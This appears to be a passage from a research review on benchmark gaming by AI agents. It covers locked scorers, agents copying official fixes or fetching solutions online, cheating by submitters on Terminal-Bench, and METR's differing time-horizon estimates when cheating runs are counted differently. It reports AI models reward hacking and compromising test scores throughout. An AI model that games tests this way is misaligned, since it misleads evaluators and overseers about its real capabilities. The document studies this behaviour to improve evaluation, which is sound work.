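When Atinafu and Cohen locked the scorer in their machine-learning experiments, compromised scores fell from half of the runs to none. This followed from the design, because the locked system takes the score from an untouched copy of the scorer. The result doesn't show whether agents with more capable models or more time would find another way to compromise the score. Atinafu and Cohen also counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, so their count could include harmless edits.

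The lock lengthens runs by 25 to 31 percent, so an evaluator could complete only 76 to 80 protected runs in the time 100 unprotected runs take, and her margin of error would grow by roughly an eighth. The log of which files each agent read recorded no agent reading the test data during training, but the logging software can miss reads made through a separate program.

Evidence from companies is less systematic and mixed. Hamin and Edelman report that Scale AI, after seeing models look up benchmark answers, blocked their access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are available, and performance fell by about 15 percent. Most of that drop probably came from preventing gaming, though some may reflect honest research that the models could no longer do. Poolside removed old code histories that contained the answers, but then found several deeper layers of gaming in its transcripts. It says that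 patching benchmarks could not solve the deepest ones. Poolside's account is useful but hard to check because it describes the company's own system.

### Cheating by the people who submit agents

Public leaderboards usually score a model together with its "harness", the software that gives it instructions and tools. If the harness contains the answers, the score is false even if the model does nothing unusual.

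Terminal-Bench makes this distinction in an undated statement about its leaderboard. It uses "reward hacking" for a model that exploits a loophole, and "cheating" for a submitter who alters the benchmark to an agent's advantage or gives the agent information about particular tasks. The team scores a run as zero for reward hacking and removes the whole submission for cheating. Submitters must now provide a record of every passing run, and a language-model judge will examine these records.

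The causes differ across the team's examples. One company, OpenBlock, changed the time limits in an early submission and said it hadn't known this was against the rules. It also stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, for which it has apologized. Another, QuantFlow, uploaded the tests along with its agent, which it says was an accident. Neither the encrypted solutions nor the uploaded tests are evidence about whether models game tests more as they become more capable, because a weaker model in the same harness would have had the same help.

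ForgeCode's agent is a harder case. It began each task by writing a file of instructions for itself, and in several runs it fetched the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The Terminal-Bench team lists this under cheating but applied the penalty for reward hacking, which is a score of zero for those runs. The company built an agent that writes such a file, but by the team's account the agent itself found the answers. Someone could separate the model's influence from the harness's by running the same model in a different harness and a different model in the same harness.

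A model can also distort a leaderboard by gaming the test without the submitter's help. Wang and colleagues cite a report that IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a claimed score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench, got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying official fixes from the code's history. Without those answers, its score would be about 61 percent. CAISI had looked for the same behaviour in its logs and found no model that viewed the official fix for its task. A near-zero rate in one group of models therefore did not predict the rate for another model on the same benchmark.

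### One model with three time horizons

When gaming is common, a model's score can depend more on how the evaluator counts the gaming than on what the model does. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. It counted the cheating runs in three ways.

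| How METR counted the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

A small example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 30 hours. It solves two honestly, games four and fails four. Counting the gamed runs as failures gives a success rate of 20 percent and a time horizon that is probably below 30 hours. Counting them as successes gives 60 percent and a horizon that is probably above 30 hours. Leaving them out gives two successes in six runs, or 33 percent, but the estimate then rests on only six runs. METR found that leaving out the gamed runs removed all of its data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

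Counting a gamed run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes that it could. The run doesn't show which assumption is right, because the model never finished an honest attempt. If a company needs an agent with a time horizon of at least 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on METR's usual method and passes on either of the other two. NIST's definition of validation requires objective evidence, and all three numbers come from the same transcripts by a stated rule.

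METR did not call any of the three a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The model's record rate of cheating in METR's tests may not support the optimization view, even though it was one of the newest models, because AISI's tests found an ordinary rate, between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. METR and AISI used different tasks, rules and detectors, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can change the rate.

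### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

None of these studies varies both the quality of the test and the strength of the optimization while keeping everything else the same. BenchJack repaired tests but kept the auditor the same. AISI compared models that differed in capability, developer and training all at once. ImpossibleBench comes closest, since it changed the conditions for several models on the same tasks, but it measured what agents do when honest success is impossible, and its models also differed in many ways.

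A better experiment would extend the earlier idea of training copies of one agent on different rewards. One group of copies would be rewarded for passing unit tests, and a comparison group for getting programmers' approval. Some copies in each group would get a little training and others a lot, with the same amounts in both groups. Every copy would then take the original test and a repaired one, with the same instructions, tools, time and number of attempts. Programmers who didn't know which copy had written the code would read a random sample of the code that passed.

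If the defect view is right, false passes on the repaired test should be rare for every copy. If optimization is the cause, false passes should increase with the amount of training on unit tests, even after the repair. If they increase just as much in the comparison group, greater skill is the more likely cause. The researchers should also report how often each copy gamed the tasks it couldn't solve honestly, because a more skilled copy has fewer of them.

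The reading would take much longer if gaming is rare. The programmers would need to read about 2,300 passes for each copy on each test to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a false-pass rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent. At ten minutes a pass, that is nearly 400 hours. Distinguishing 5 from 10 percent takes about 430 passes, or 72 hours. The researchers would therefore save time by choosing tasks on which gaming is fairly common.

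CAISI could run a cheaper version with CVE-Bench, where it found the most gaming. NIST has said CAISI intends to adopt the repairs in the benchmark's new version. CAISI could use both the old and the repaired tasks to test the five models that cheated successfully and several newer models, with the same instructions and detector throughout. If the old models stopped passing without exploiting the intended vulnerability but the newer ones found another way to do so, the repairs would have worked only on the old models.
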